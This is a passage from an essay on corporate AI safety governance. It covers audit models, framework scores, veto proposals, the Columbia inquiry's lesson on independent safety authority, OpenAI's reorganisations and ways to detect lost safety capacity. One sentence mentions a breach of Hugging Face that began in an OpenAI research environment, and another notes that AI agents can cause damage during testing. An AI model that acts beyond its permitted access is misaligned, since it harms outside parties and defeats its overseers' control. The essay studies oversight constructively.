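There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett cites a survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, concerned only the third line. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and an audit may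 lower a manager's perception of risk without lowering the risk itself.

AI companies' published policies include only parts of the model. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company described a central function that coordinates all its AI risk management. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for involving internal auditors. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group but only 50 percent for the power to challenge management, partly because the company's leaders can make decisions without the group.

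These scores measure what companies promise in public, and the researchers had to use their judgement to assign them. Schuett noted that the big technology companies all seem to have internal auditors, so a zero may mean only that a company's safety framework gives them no role. That gap would still be important, because an auditor who checks expenses but not model tests cannot warn the board about an unsafe release.

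The same gap can exist for models that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a dedicated team to supervise such models, overseen by a separate board. It suggests that outsiders on that board would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a research environment, which makes the proposal more relevant, but the proposal is not evidence that the arrangement works.

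### What the interviews can settle

Practitioners generally wanted both arrangements. Most of those interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* hoped that responsible-AI work would become part of every product team's routine, and most also wanted compulsory reviews before new features were released. At a workshop on the early findings, 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, be able to veto AI systems without being overridden for commercial reasons.

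Everyone at the workshop had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so the popularity of a veto there is weak evidence that it would work. Nobody can correct an absolute veto if the person using it is wrong, and someone with that much power might hesitate to use it except in the most obvious cases. A veto that only the board could overrule, with a written explanation, would partly avoid these problems.

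Interviewees can explain why a product manager ignored them, so both interview studies are good evidence of how organisational pressures affect staff. But neither compares the same company's products before and after a change of structure, so neither can show how many faults another arrangement would have caught. Both also deal mostly with present harms. The wider literature has little comparative evidence either. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

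### NASA's lesson about independence

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a better-documented case from another field. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures that might show the damage, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

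In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's safety organisation depended on the programme for its resources and could not do enough of its own analysis. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and have sole power to approve exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

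This supports one part of the case for central teams. NASA had safety staff working closely with the shuttle programme, and some of its engineers had recognised the danger. But they could not make the programme investigate, and those in charge had a schedule to keep. Moving more specialists closer to the programme would not have solved either problem.

The comparison with NASA applies only partly. NASA had written rules against debris hitting the shuttle, and an independent authority could have refused to waive them as managers gradually came to accept foam strikes as normal. AI companies have few standards that precise, so a similar authority would first have to set them, for example by deciding how often a model may help someone who is trying to build a weapon.

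AI models also change much faster than the shuttle did. The shuttle's basic design was more than 20 years old, so an engineer at headquarters could understand it without sitting beside the people who maintained it. A developer may alter a model several times in a month, and outside testers can quickly fall behind. An authority could stop a shuttle launch, which was a single event, but an AI agent can cause damage while its developers are still testing it.

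The Columbia inquiry also examined NASA's safety arrangement because it had failed. The inquiry could show how dependence on the programme weakened the safety staff, but not how often an independent authority would have made a different mistake. Its recommendation is most useful to AI companies as a rule that the people who can refuse an exception to a safety requirement should not depend for their budget on the people who want it.

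### OpenAI's robotics team

Companies also reorganise the teams that develop new AI capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* relayed Fortune's report that robotics research would move under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and that work on hardware and practical uses would join the applied organisation under Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI said robotics remained part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed up progress.

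Much of this resembles what happened to OpenAI's safety teams. The company moved specialists into larger groups and said the work would benefit. It was also preparing to go public, and Sam Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". The similarity makes it less likely that OpenAI singles out safety teams when it reorganises. Its preference for large, general research groups may explain part of what happened to Superalignment and Preparedness.

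But OpenAI had a technical reason for absorbing robotics, and others could check it. The company had concluded that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. In an Nvidia simulation study cited by Fortune, an agent using Astra succeeded in 74.8 percent of attempts, compared with 51 percent for the leading specialised models. When OpenAI replied to the reports about Preparedness, it named only its head of safety and offered no comparable evidence that separate leaders for each risk would produce better tests.

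The incentives after the two changes also differ. Chen and Brockman both benefit if the robots work, and everyone will notice if they don't. A research manager who takes over safety tests may have to delay a model because of the results, and outsiders won't see that a test was skipped. The same reorganisation is therefore riskier for a safety team than for a robotics team.

OpenAI ended an earlier robotics programme in 2020 and rebuilt it in 2024, a gap that probably meant lost time. A four-year gap in testing whether models can help make biological weapons would cover many releases, and rebuilding the team afterwards would not undo any harm.

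### The teams that do not make the news

Reporters cover dissolutions of safety teams but rarely cover a team that does the same job for seven years, which can mislead readers even if every story is accurate. In a hypothetical year, the large AI companies reorganise ten of their 40 safety teams and ten of their 40 teams that build new abilities. If journalists cover eight of the safety cases and two of the others, readers will conclude that companies are four times as likely to reorganise a safety team, although the rates are equal.

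The actual rates may differ. Finding out would require listing both kinds of team at the start of a year and checking on all of them at the end. The known cases at least show that companies often reorganise other AI staff too. Meta broke up its whole central AI organisation in 2022, and in 2024 Google moved its large-model teams to DeepMind along with its responsible-AI researchers.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central team set up in 2019, survived the layoffs that ended the ethics and society team and was still starting new programmes in 2025.

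The office may have lasted because the company's rules depend on it. Product teams have to report sensitive uses to the office, so closing it would have meant rewriting the process. The ethics and society team offered help that product groups could decline, which made it easier to cut. One company's experience can't establish a general rule, and a team can also survive because it rarely obstructs anyone's work.

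Favourable evidence is also selective, because companies choose which figures to publish and are more likely to announce that a safety team has grown than that it has shrunk. Harms that a team prevented leave little public trace, so an effective team may look idle.

### Telling a routine reorganisation from a loss

The best evidence would compare the same tasks before and after a change, and compare the safety team with other teams in the company:

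| Evidence | Suggests a routine change | Suggests lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Each earlier test has a named owner and still takes place before release | Tests disappear, or staff get less time for them |
| Staff | Specialists leave at about the same rate as other researchers | Specialists leave faster, or managers give them other work |
| Resources | Computing power and staff time keep up with the number of models | Each new model gets less of both |
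| Influence | Findings still lead to fixes and delays | Managers accept more known risks without explanation |
| Appeals | Staff can still take an objection to someone who does not run the launch | The manager responsible for the launch has the last word |

Headcount is the figure companies quote most readily, but it can rise while the number of staff available for each model falls. If 40 specialists test two major models a year, the company has 20 for each. If it then hires ten more but releases five models a year, it could truthfully announce that its safety staff had grown by a quarter, although the number for each model had halved to ten.

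The comparison with other teams matters because all reorganisations disrupt work. If 20 percent of both the safety specialists and the robotics researchers leave within a year, the company probably has a general problem keeping staff. If only 5 percent of the robotics researchers leave, the company needs to explain the difference. One year may be too short for a fair judgement, since people need time to settle into new groups, but a company should be able to say who runs each test before then.

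Outsiders can already check some of this by comparing the system cards for models released before and after a reorganisation, looking for missing tests or vaguer results. They usually cannot see whether managers overruled an objection. TNW proposed watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers the problem first. That would be informative, but announced pauses tend to involve the most obvious dangers. A record of close decisions, including those where safety staff lost the argument, would reveal more about their influence. An internal auditor or outside assessor could examine that record in confidence and publish how often managers rejected the specialists' advice and whether they gave reasons.
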